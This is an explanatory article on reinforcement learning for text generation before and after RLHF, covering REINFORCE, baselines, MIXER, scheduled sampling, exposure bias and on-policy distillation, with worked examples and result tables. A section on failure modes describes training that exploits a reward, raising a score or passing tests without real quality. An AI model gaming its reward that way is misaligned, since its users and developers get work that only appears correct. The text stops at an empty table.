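# What reinforcement learning for text generation had found before RLHF, and what was carried over or rediscovered

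## Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning for text generation trains a language model on scores for whole outputs. The model writes a translation, a summary or an answer, a scoring procedure grades the finished text, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely. The older alternative, still the first stage of nearly every system, trains the model to imitate human-written text.

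Around 2015 researchers began to apply reinforcement learning to neural networks for translation, summarisation and image captioning. From 2019 others used it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was later used to train ChatGPT. Since late 2024 reinforcement learning has become the main way of training models to reason through mathematics and code. The early researchers worked with far smaller models but met many of the same difficulties. Later researchers built some of the early findings directly into their systems and rediscovered others. Some findings stopped being true once the models became stronger.

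### Generating text and imitating it

A language model produces text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given an input $x$, such as a German sentence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it to the text so far, and asks the model for the next set of probabilities, until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a complete output $y$ is therefore a product:

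$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If a three-token output has probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 at its three positions, the whole output has probability 0.36.

Maximum likelihood training adjusts $\theta$ to make human-written outputs more probable. At each position, the model receives the preceding human-written text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next human-written token. For the three tokens above, the losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11. The method is stable and takes little compute because every token in the training data provides a separate error signal.

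In late 2015, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues criticized next-token training for two reasons in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. First, the model trains on human-written prefixes but must later continue its own, a problem called exposure bias. Second, the loss is computed token by token, while researchers judged the finished systems by scores for whole sentences.

The usual scores were BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Both count word sequences that the output shares with a human reference. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the precisions for sequences of one to four words and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2 measures recall, the share of the reference's word pairs that also occur in the output. If the reference is "the committee approved the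 plan on Monday" and the system writes "the committee approved the plan", the output contains four of the reference's six word pairs, so its ROUGE-2 recall is two thirds. Every sequence in the output occurs in the reference, so BLEU would give it a perfect score if there were no penalty for short outputs.

Neither score works as a loss in ordinary training. Gradient methods need a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, but BLEU stays constant until a word of the output changes, then jumps. Maximum likelihood was used as a smooth substitute, but in some cases it was a poor one. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a Chinese sentence whose reference translation mentions "two senate foreign affairs policy assistants". The paper's maximum likelihood system translated the phrase as "a chinese foreign office assistant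 policy assistant", which is wrong as a whole even though each word is plausible after the one before.

Shen and colleagues trained translation models directly on a sentence-level version of BLEU. For each source sentence they sampled up to 100 candidate translations, added the human reference, scored them all, and moved probability towards the candidates that scored well. On Chinese-English test sets, BLEU rose by up to 7.2 points over maximum likelihood training. The gains were much smaller for English-French (29.88 to 31.30) and English-German (16.45 to 18.02). Two people also compared 100 pairs of Chinese-English translations without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred the BLEU-trained model's version in about 54% of cases and the maximum-likelihood model's in about 23%. This small test gave some reason to think that the higher scores meant better translations.

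The choice of score also mattered. Ranzato and colleagues' summariser scored 5.80 on BLEU when trained on ROUGE, 8.16 when trained by maximum likelihood, and 9.32 when trained on BLEU. Training on a metric improves a system's score on that metric but may lower its score on a closely related one. Within a year, other translation groups had also begun training on evaluation metrics. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), which describes an entry to a translation competition, cites the "disconnect" between maximum likelihood and BLEU as its reason for adopting Shen and colleagues' method.

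### REINFORCE and the baseline

In standard reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a learner that chooses actions. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) defines the state as the input plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. The transition is deterministic because choosing a token just appends it to the text. The reward usually arrives once, at the end, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) sets every reward before the final token to zero. Since only the policy's choices change the text, one can equally treat the whole output as a single action with a single reward.

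The aim is to maximise the expected reward, the average score of the policy's outputs weighted by how likely each one is:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

No one can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 20 words there are $10^{80}$ possible outputs. The way round it is an identity from calculus, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of the sum back into an average over the policy's own outputs:

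$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The expected reward is an average over the policy's outputs, so its gradient can be estimated from samples. The algorithm samples an output from the policy, obtains its reward, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes that output more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. The reward function doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can be BLEU, a human rating or a pass-or-fail check. Because the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the update weights every token by the same reward.

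This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. Williams (1992) introduced it for small networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, long before anyone used it on text. Williams proved that the sampled update is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it averages out to the true gradient over many samples. He also covered the case of one reward at the end of a sequence, and reported that learning was especially slow in that case because the algorithm spreads "credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

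His version already contained a baseline, a number $b$ that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before the update. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, this leaves the average update unchanged. The extra term is $b$ times the sum of $\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all outputs, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The baseline does change individual updates. Without it, any positive reward makes the sampled output more likely, even if that output is the worst the policy could have produced. If the baseline is close to the average reward, below-average outputs become less likely instead.

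A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a policy can produce only three translations of a sentence. Translation A has probability 0.6 and reward 0.4, B has probability 0.3 and reward 0.5, and C has probability 0.1 and reward 0.9. The policy's favourite is the worst of the three. The expected reward is

$$J = 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.48$$

Let each translation have a logit, the raw number that the softmax function turns into a probability. For a softmax, the derivative of $\log p_i$ with respect to logit $j$ is $1 - p_j$ if $i = j$ and $-p_j$ otherwise. Putting this into the formula for $\nabla J$ gives

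$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = p_j\,(r_j - J)$$

The exact gradients are then $0.6 \times (0.4 - 0.48) = -0.048$ for A, $0.3 \times (0.5 - 0.48) = 0.006$ for B and $0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.48) = 0.042$ for C. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the expected reward from 0.480 to about 0.484. C's reward is far above the average, but its logit rises slowly because the policy seldom produces C and the gradient is scaled by the probability $p_j$.

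REINFORCE does not have these exact values. It draws one translation and updates all three logits from that draw:

| Translation drawn | Chance | Update to A, B, C without a baseline | Update to A, B, C with baseline 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.160, −0.120, −0.040 | −0.032, 0.024, 0.008 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.300, 0.350, −0.050 | −0.012, 0.014, −0.002 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.540, −0.270, 0.810 | −0.252, −0.126, 0.378 |
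| Average | | −0.048, 0.006, 0.042 | −0.048, 0.006, 0.042 |

Both columns average to the exact gradient. Without a baseline, six draws in ten push A up, which is the wrong direction, and the method depends on rare, large corrections from the other draws. With the baseline, drawing A pushes A down, and the total variance of the update falls to about a tenth of its value, from about 0.187 to about 0.019. Researchers have tried many baselines, including a running average of past rewards and a second network that predicts the reward.

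The update closely resembles maximum likelihood training. As Ranzato and colleagues point out, the target is the sampled word instead of the human-written one, and the reward minus the baseline determines whether the update makes that word more or less likely, and how strongly.

### RLHF and RLVR

RLHF replaces BLEU with a learned imitation of human judgement. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022, as three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model by maximum likelihood on example answers, about 10,000 of them in the early recipe. In the second, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, to score the preferred answer higher. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts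 for this stage. In the third, developers train the fine-tuned model, now the policy, to increase its score from the reward model. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here. The usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update and takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. Training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the penalty is for moving the policy's distribution away from that of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

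Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and an answer earns 1 if its final number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests. Lambert helped coin the name in the Tülu 3 project of 2024, and he credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models trained successfully this way. The method has grown quickly since. Reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of its training total, and by 2026 a single experiment on how such training scales could take up to 100,000. Many developers have dropped the KL penalty, because the runs are longer and a check is harder to over-optimise than a reward model. A statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning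 from Human Feedback* (2026), treats RLVR and RLHF as complementary, since RLVR works where a program can check the answer and RLHF is still needed where quality is a matter of judgement. RLVR's main difficulty is finding any correct answers when rewards are rare.

### What can go wrong

Five kinds of failure recur in this literature, and the three translations can illustrate all of them.

Training exploits a reward when it raises the score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Suppose C scores 0.9 because its phrases match the reference, even though they make no sense together. The gradient on C is still 0.042, because the formula contains only the score. Checks are harder to exploit than reward models, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a program can pass its tests without being correct.

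A policy can also drift from natural language. $J$ accounts for fluency only if the reward does, so training will favour an ungrammatical string that scores well. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the KL penalty crucial because optimising against the reward model without it makes the text less coherent.

Loss of variety is harder to call a malfunction, because the policy in the example can reach the highest possible expected reward, 0.9, only by producing C every time. Any probability left on A or B lowers the expected reward, even if a reader would accept all three translations. The policy may also settle on the wrong output. Williams noted in 1992 that a simple two-action algorithm of this family always ends up choosing the same action every time, with some chance that it is the inferior one.

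Noisy labels are mistakes in the rewards. If a rater scores C at 0.9 on average but varies from day to day, the average update stays the same but individual updates vary more. If the rater consistently misjudges one kind of translation, the average update is also wrong. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists how a checker's false acceptances and false rejections affect policy gradient training as one of the field's open problems. By October 2026 there were enough papers on the subject for a synthesis, *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

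The strangest of the five is a better test score after training on rewards that held no useful information about the task. If A, B and C all earned the same reward, every exact gradient in the example would be zero, so any improvement would have to come from some other part of the procedure.

### Tracing a finding from one literature to the next

Four things could have happened later to an early finding about any of these failures. Checking whether a later paper cites the earlier work, and whether its design uses the finding, helps to tell which one did.

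| Outcome | Citation | Design and results |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over | The later paper cites the finding, or its route can be traced | The method, or a safeguard in it, follows from the finding |
| Cited in passing | The later paper cites the finding | The design would be the same without it |
| Found again | No citation and no visible route | The later paper reports the same effect or arrives at the same remedy |
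| No longer held | With or without a citation | A test under new conditions gives a different result |

Outcomes such as "carried over" apply to individual findings, and one paper, such as *Back to Basics*, can supply evidence for more than one finding. *Back to Basics* argues that RLHF should treat a whole answer as one action and train with plain REINFORCE. It bases its method on this formulation, for which it cites two 2017 translation papers where models learned from ratings of whole sentences. The formulation was clearly carried over, and the route is easy to trace because Julia Kreutzer was an author of both *Back to Basics* and one of the 2017 papers.

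Ahmadian and colleagues also cite earlier papers, starting with Ranzato and colleagues, that had found REINFORCE too noisy for the enormous number of possible texts. They argue that this finding came from models with random or weak starting points. A strong pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, which makes erratic updates much less likely. In their experiments, the basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across every dataset and model they tried. The early finding no longer held for these stronger models, but it was sound for the models of 2015 and could hold again wherever the starting model is weak.

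A citation alone is weak evidence that a paper used earlier work. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on RLVR with unreliable checkers, cites Williams's paper and both of the 2017 translation papers. The citations show knowledge of the early work, but one has to look at the method to learn whether the paper used it.

A missing citation also doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work. They pick up ideas from colleagues, textbooks and shared code, and they cut references to fit a page limit or a theme. The history chapter of Lambert's book goes from early work on robots and Atari games to the first RLHF on language models in 2019, and leaves out the translation and summarisation research of 2015 to 2018. Lambert says the chapter is not comprehensive and concentrates on the recent work that led to ChatGPT, so the omission doesn't show what he has or hasn't read. "Found again" therefore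 describes only the published record, and a letter or an old code repository could prove it wrong.

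## Training a model on its own output

The obvious remedy for exposure bias is to let the model write some of its own prefixes during training. But once a prefix departs from the human text, that text no longer shows what the next word should be. The methods differ mainly in what they use as a target instead.

### Scheduled sampling

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) trains a model to predict the next token of a human text, whether the previous token it receives is the true one or one sampled from its own predictions. The algorithm chooses between the two at random at each position. At first it always picks the true token, which is ordinary maximum likelihood training. The probability of picking the model's token then rises on a fixed schedule, such as a straight line or an S-shaped curve, until most tokens come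 from the model. The change has to be gradual because an untrained model's samples are close to random.

On image captions, the method raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6 with 75,000 training images, and the group's entry won the 2015 captioning challenge on MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. A model that received only its own tokens as input from the start of training scored 11.2. Part of the gain had little to do with the model's own mistakes, since replacing true tokens with random words from the vocabulary already raised the score to 29.2. Bengio and colleagues also trained a network to produce parse trees, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 86.54 to 88.08. With only 40,000 training sentences, they could not tell whether this came from reducing the mismatch between training and generation or from less overfitting.

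Within months, Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the objective is faulty. Suppose the real data consists of two sequences, AA and BB, which occur equally often. When the algorithm replaces the first symbol with a sample from the model, the second symbol still comes from the real sequence, so it is equally likely to be A or B whatever the model sampled. If the algorithm does this half the time, the training target after an A is A only three quarters of the time. A perfect learner with unlimited data would therefore produce AB or BA, which never occur in the real data, a quarter of the time. If the schedule ran until every prefix came from the model, that share would rise to half. The model would then have learned how often each symbol occurs at each position, but not how one symbol depends on another.

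Ranzato and colleagues illustrated the same objection with an example. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far generated "I took a walk", scheduled sampling trains it to generate "walk" again. Huszár guessed that the method succeeded in the captioning challenge because training had stopped before it converged on the wrong answer.

Huszár also proposed a different objective. Let $P$ be the distribution of real text and $Q$ the model's. Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence $\text{KL}(P\|Q)$, an average over real text, which mainly penalises a model for giving real text too little probability. The reverse divergence is an average over the model's own output:

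$$\text{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right]$$

Reverse KL divergence penalises a model for writing things that hardly ever occur in real text, which is closer to what a reader cares about, but the model may leave out rarer kinds of real text. Computing it also requires $P(y)$, the true probability of whatever the model writes, which is unknown. Huszár therefore judged the objective impractical and suggested approximating it by adversarial training.

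### MIXER

MIXER, an algorithm by Ranzato and colleagues, replaces the target word with a reward for the finished text, so it doesn't need a correct next word after a faulty prefix. The main obstacle was the size of the search. With some 10,000 words to choose from at each position, REINFORCE almost never samples text worth rewarding when it starts from an untrained model.

MIXER therefore starts by training the model with maximum likelihood for 20 to 25 passes through the data. In one of the paper's examples, this lowers the model's perplexity from close to 10,000, the vocabulary size, to about 50. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

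The algorithm then has the model write more of the sentence in stages, starting from the end. For the first five passes, the model receives the human-written words up to the last two or three positions, trains on them with the usual maximum likelihood loss, and samples the remaining words itself. REINFORCE trains those sampled words on the BLEU or ROUGE score of the resulting sentence. For the next five passes the model samples the last four or six words, and so on until it writes the whole sentence and training uses only REINFORCE. A 15-word headline takes eight stages if each stage adds two words. At first the sampled ending is short and always follows human-written words, so it has a fair chance of a useful score.

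The algorithm also learns the baseline, using a linear function of the network's internal state to predict the final reward at each position and adjusting that function to reduce its squared error. Ranzato and colleagues kept this error from changing the main network, to prevent a feedback loop between the two.

"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" tested MIXER on writing headlines for news stories (about 179,000 training pairs), translating subtitles of TED talks from German to English (153,000 pairs) and captioning images (80,000 images). On each task, the trained model chose the most likely word at every step.

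| Task | Score | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

Plain REINFORCE is missing from the table because Ranzato and colleagues never got it to converge in a reasonable time. Earlier work on vision and speech had also started REINFORCE from a pretrained network. Ranzato and colleagues found that switching to REINFORCE gradually was also important on all three tasks.

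MIXER trains the model both on its own prefixes and on the metric used for testing, so its gains don't show how much harm exposure bias had done. The scheduled sampling column gives a rough idea, because that method changes the prefixes without using the metric. Scheduled sampling gained 2.4 points in translation, compared with MIXER's 3.0, but it lowered the score in headline writing, so MIXER's gain there probably came from training on ROUGE.

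### How errors could compound

Ranzato and colleagues took the idea of training on a model's own decisions from the earlier algorithms SEARN (2009) and DAgger (2011). DAgger comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. The best-known argument that exposure bias should matter also comes from imitation learning, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) sets it out for language models.

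Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's average error per step in situations that the expert would have reached, and $T$ the number of steps. If mistakes have no consequences, the expected total is $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the learner into situations unlike any in its training, and it errs at every step from then on. A mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ errors, and adding up over all positions gives roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell's analysis of 2010 puts the learner's total excess error $R$ between two bounds:

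$$T\epsilon \;\le\; R \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

A popular calculation oversimplifies the danger. If a model errs on 1% of tokens, the chance that it writes 100 tokens without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The calculation assumes that every token is clearly right or wrong, that the error rate is the same at every position, and that errors are independent, so one error does not make later errors more likely. Under those assumptions, the expected number of errors in 100 tokens is one, exactly the lower bound $T\epsilon$. The calculation also counts a text with a single harmless slip as a failure.

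Errors compound only if a mistake spoils what follows. If each token has a 1% chance of error and the first error ruins every later token, the expected number of bad tokens is 0.53 in a text of 10 tokens and 1.97 in a text of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples that number. Whether real models' errors grow this fast or only in proportion to length depends on how well the models recover after a mistake.

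DAgger's solution is to let the learner act, ask an expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data, and train again. For text, this requires an expert who can supply the best next word after any prefix, however odd. Ranzato and colleagues considered that generally intractable, so they used a reward instead.

### Measuring the effect

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether models recover from their own errors. They were prompted in part by the finding that language GANs, which are meant to avoid exposure bias, wrote no better than models trained by maximum likelihood. They trained a 16-layer transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. They then gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more words written by either a person or the model,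 and had it write the next 20. If exposure bias were serious, the model should write better after human prefixes than after its own, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

The advantage of continuing from human text rather than the model's own was 1% or less on five automatic scores. It grew slightly on one of them, a measure of diversity, from 0.2% to 0.8%, and showed no clear trend on the others. With 60-word prefixes, human raters also saw little difference in the quality of the continuations, scoring them 3.61 out of 5 after human text and 3.59 after the model's own. The gap in consistency with the preceding text was larger, 3.93 against 3.80, but it is harder to be consistent with a flawed prefix. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the human prefix, the score fell by 6% to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing, an effect they call self-recovery.

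He and colleagues point out a weakness in this design. Even after a human prefix, only the first new word is predicted from human text alone. They therefore ran a second test on that word, using a larger model's output in place of human text so that the true probabilities would be known. The mismatch again made results only slightly worse, mostly by 1% to 2%. A low figure doesn't prove that a model writes well, because a model that ignored its prefix altogether would pass both tests.

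Models may recover less well from their own errors on unfamiliar input. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English system on medical text and tested it on software manuals, law, the Koran and film subtitles. The system often hallucinated, writing fluent English unrelated to the source. It translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", which sounds like text from a medicine leaflet. They then continued training with Shen and colleagues' minimum risk method, which learns from the model's own translations.

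On medical text, the extra training barely changed BLEU (58.9 before, 58.8 after), and hallucinations were already rare, at 1% to 2%. This fits with the small effects He and colleagues found on familiar material. On the other subjects, BLEU rose from 11.2 to 12.0, and the share of hallucinations fell from 33% to 26%. In a second pair of systems, trained without a smoothing technique, the share fell from 35% to 29%. Two native speakers of German judged 500 unfamiliar sentences per system, and the reductions were statistically significant.

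To look for the mechanism, Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability that each system gave, word by word, to the correct translation and to an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. After the first few words, the system trained by maximum likelihood gave both about the same probability, so once it had begun a wrong sentence, the source text barely lowered the probability of finishing it. Minimum risk training widened the gap in favour of the correct translation. Like MIXER, it changes both the objective and the prefixes the model trains on, so the experiment supports exposure bias as a cause but does not isolate it.

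Arora and colleagues measured accumulation over longer texts. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each, up to a total of 512. A copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia served as the expert. The error at each step was the divergence between the two models' predictions, and Arora and colleagues compared its total on the model's own text with what it would have been on human prefixes. The excess over that minimum depended on how the system picked its tokens:

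| How the next token is picked | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search over five candidates | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling from the model's distribution | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from a flattened distribution | 25% | 16% |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as nearly quadratic, which refers to the shape of the curve. Errors did accumulate, but the measured totals were only 1.25 to 1.7 times the minimum, while the upper bound at these lengths would allow hundreds of times the minimum. The expert was itself a language model trained on human text, so its predictions on GPT-2's more repetitive output may not have been reliable.

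These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. He and colleagues sampled at random and used prefixes of at most about 100 words, which gave errors little chance to build up. Arora and colleagues found the most trouble in long texts generated without random sampling, and Wang and Sennrich found it on unfamiliar subjects. In the models of that period, exposure bias did modest harm in ordinary use and more harm under these harder conditions. Reasoning models now write answers of thousands of tokens, so the evidence from long texts has become more relevant.

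### On-policy distillation

RLHF and RLVR both train a model on its own output, so they remove the mismatch as a by-product, but they usually provide only one reward for a whole answer. In distillation, by contrast, a small student model learns to match a larger teacher, which provides a target for every token. But in the standard version, the student trains on text it did not generate. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described this drawback in terms similar to those used in 2015, saying that the student learns in contexts the teacher often reaches, which may not be the ones the student will reach.

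On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes an answer $\hat{y}$ to a prompt $x$. The teacher then reads the answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position, and training reduces the divergence between the two models along the way:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]$$

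Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. In practice the algorithm often uses only the sampled token and treats $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta$ as that token's reward. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is $-2.3$ and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is $+0.47$. A 1,000-token answer yields 1,000 such rewards from a single forward pass of the teacher.

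The teacher serves as DAgger's expert, which Ranzato and colleagues could not provide. It also makes Huszár's objective practical, because it can assign a probability to anything the student writes, whereas the distribution of real text is unknown. The divergence is measured in the direction Huszár recommended.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) includes a small test in which the teacher and student were the same size, both versions of Google's FLAN-T5 Large. After supervised training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems, compared with 14.4% for the student before distillation. Students trained by distillation scored higher than the teacher, and those that learned on their own output scored highest.

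The method also appears to need less compute than reinforcement learning. According to Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, the lab brought a model to 70% on a 2024 mathematics competition in 1,800 GPU hours, where reinforcement learning had needed 17,920.

The clearest evidence of accumulated error comes from a study of compressed models. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) stored each weight of small language models in an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits instead of 16, which severely damaged their performance. Distillation on fixed text then restored some abilities more than others. Three models from the Qwen3 family recovered 86% of their original performance on questions that required no writing. They recovered 56% to 59% on tasks with answers of about 130 tokens, 27% on MATH-500 (competition problems with answers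 of about 410 tokens), and 16% on problems with answers of about 3,200 tokens. Problems with longer answers are usually harder too, so length may not explain the whole decline, but the way the models failed points to accumulated error. In a sample of 200 MATH-500 problems, the smallest model at 2.79 bits ended 70% of its answers in repetition, compared with 12% before compression.

Chen and colleagues then trained the compressed models on their own answers, with an uncompressed model as teacher and an added reward for correct results. In the same small model, repetition fell from 70% to 17%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the 27.2% it scored before compression. Across four models and both levels of compression, average recovery on MATH-500 rose from 35% to 70%. The added reward may explain some of this improvement. Further training on fixed text for the same number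 of steps helped much less.

The early idea was carried over. Chen and colleagues name DAgger, scheduled sampling and MIXER as earlier attempts to solve the same problem, and they base their method on the same diagnosis. They don't mention Huszár as a precursor, and they choose the reverse divergence partly because it can be estimated from student samples alone, so the resemblance to his work may be a coincidence. Less has survived of the two 2015 algorithms. On-policy distillation doesn't use the coin flip or the misaligned target of scheduled sampling, and the student writes whole answers from the beginning instead of taking over a few words at a time, as in MIXER. It still needs a reasonable starting point. Immediately after compression, the Qwen3 models solved none of the mathematics or coding problems, so Chen and colleagues had to begin by training on fixed text, much as MIXER begins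 with maximum likelihood.

### Teachers on unfamiliar text

DAgger assumes an expert whose advice is good in any situation. A teacher model may not meet that condition, because a weak student's half-finished answer can be as unfamiliar to the teacher as the 2015 translation systems' own mistakes were to them. Wang, Yan and colleagues call this "reversed exposure bias" in *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) and argue that on-policy distillation causes it by design.

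Some of the evidence is weak. Two large teachers gave the student's tokens lower probability than the student did, but this has to happen on average whenever two models differ, since a KL divergence is never negative. The teacher's predictions on student text also moved further from its predictions on its own text as the answers grew longer, but different texts have different likely next words anyway.

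*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this more directly by having the teacher finish answers that the student had begun. The longer the student's part, the closer the teacher's accuracy fell to the student's own. In a training experiment from the same paper, with a student of 0.6 billion parameters and a teacher of 4 billion, supervision on the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as supervision on all of it, while supervision on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. Together these results are good evidence that the teacher's guidance becomes less useful as the student's answer gets longer.

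Both papers propose a remedy. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* gives less weight to tokens that come after the student and teacher have already disagreed a lot. This mainly sped up training. After ten steps, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 49.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 42.4% without the reweighting. By the end of training, the scores were 49.7% and 48.0%.

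Wang and colleagues stop the student model when the teacher model assigns too low a probability to one of the student's reasoning steps. The threshold is more lenient where the teacher is uncertain. Their algorithm goes back to the step where the probability fell most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before that step. The student trains on a text that contains its own mistake followed by the correction. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

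Exposure bias can also be reduced without training on the student's output. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define exposure bias as the scheduled sampling paper does, but train the student on the teacher's text. They mix two kinds of target, the teacher's full distribution over next tokens and a single token drawn from it. The mixture made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text and more closely on the student's own. They attribute this to steps that allow only one right token, such as a plus or minus sign in a derivation, where a single target keeps the student from spreading probability over wrong tokens. Across seven pairs of models, their methods beat on-policy distillation with about a tenth of the training compute.

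## Translations and summaries that scored higher but read no better

Training on BLEU or ROUGE is worthwhile only if readers also prefer the results. Translation researchers had reason to doubt that they would even before neural systems took over. Preslav Nakov, Francisco Guzmán and Stephan Vogel reported in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (2012) that tuning a statistical translation system on BLEU one sentence at a time made its output too short.

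Part of the reason is that BLEU is a measure for whole test sets. A single sentence often shares no four-word sequence with its reference, and its score is then zero because BLEU takes a geometric mean. The usual fix adds one to both the number of matching sequences and the total. This raises 2 matches out of 4 (50%) to 3 out of 5 (60%), but raises 10 out of 20 (also 50%) only to 11 out of 21 (52%). Short translations contain fewer sequences, so they gain more from the fix, while BLEU's penalty for short translations stays the same.

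### GLEU and Google's human evaluation

Google's researchers also considered BLEU unsuitable for single sentences. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe a neural system built for Google's translation service and a replacement reward called GLEU. It counts all sequences of one to four tokens. If the output contains $n_{\text{out}}$ of them, the reference contains $n_{\text{ref}}$, and $m$ match, then

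$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{m}{n_{\text{out}}},\ \frac{m}{n_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

The first fraction is precision and the second is recall. The reference "the committee approved the plan on Monday" contains 22 sequences of one to four words. The output "the committee approved the plan" contains 14, and all of them match, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.64. GLEU is the lower of the two, 0.64. Swapping the two sentences would give the same score, so outputs that are too short or too long both lose points. A sentence without a four-word match can still score above zero.

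Wu and colleagues trained their English-French model by maximum likelihood, which took about six days on 96 GPUs. They then spent about three more days on reinforcement learning, mixing in a little of the maximum likelihood loss and using the average reward of 15 sampled translations as the baseline. English-French BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92. English-German BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the tuning data.

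Part of the French gain came from better control of length and completeness, which Google could also get more easily by adjusting the search. On the tuning data, reinforcement learning added 1.7 points when the system searched only for the most probable translation, but 0.8 when the search also corrected for length and penalised translations that skipped part of the source.

Wu and colleagues combined eight models into an ensemble for the human evaluation. For each of 500 sentences, people fluent in both languages saw four translations side by side and scored each one from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

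| English-French translation | BLEU | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
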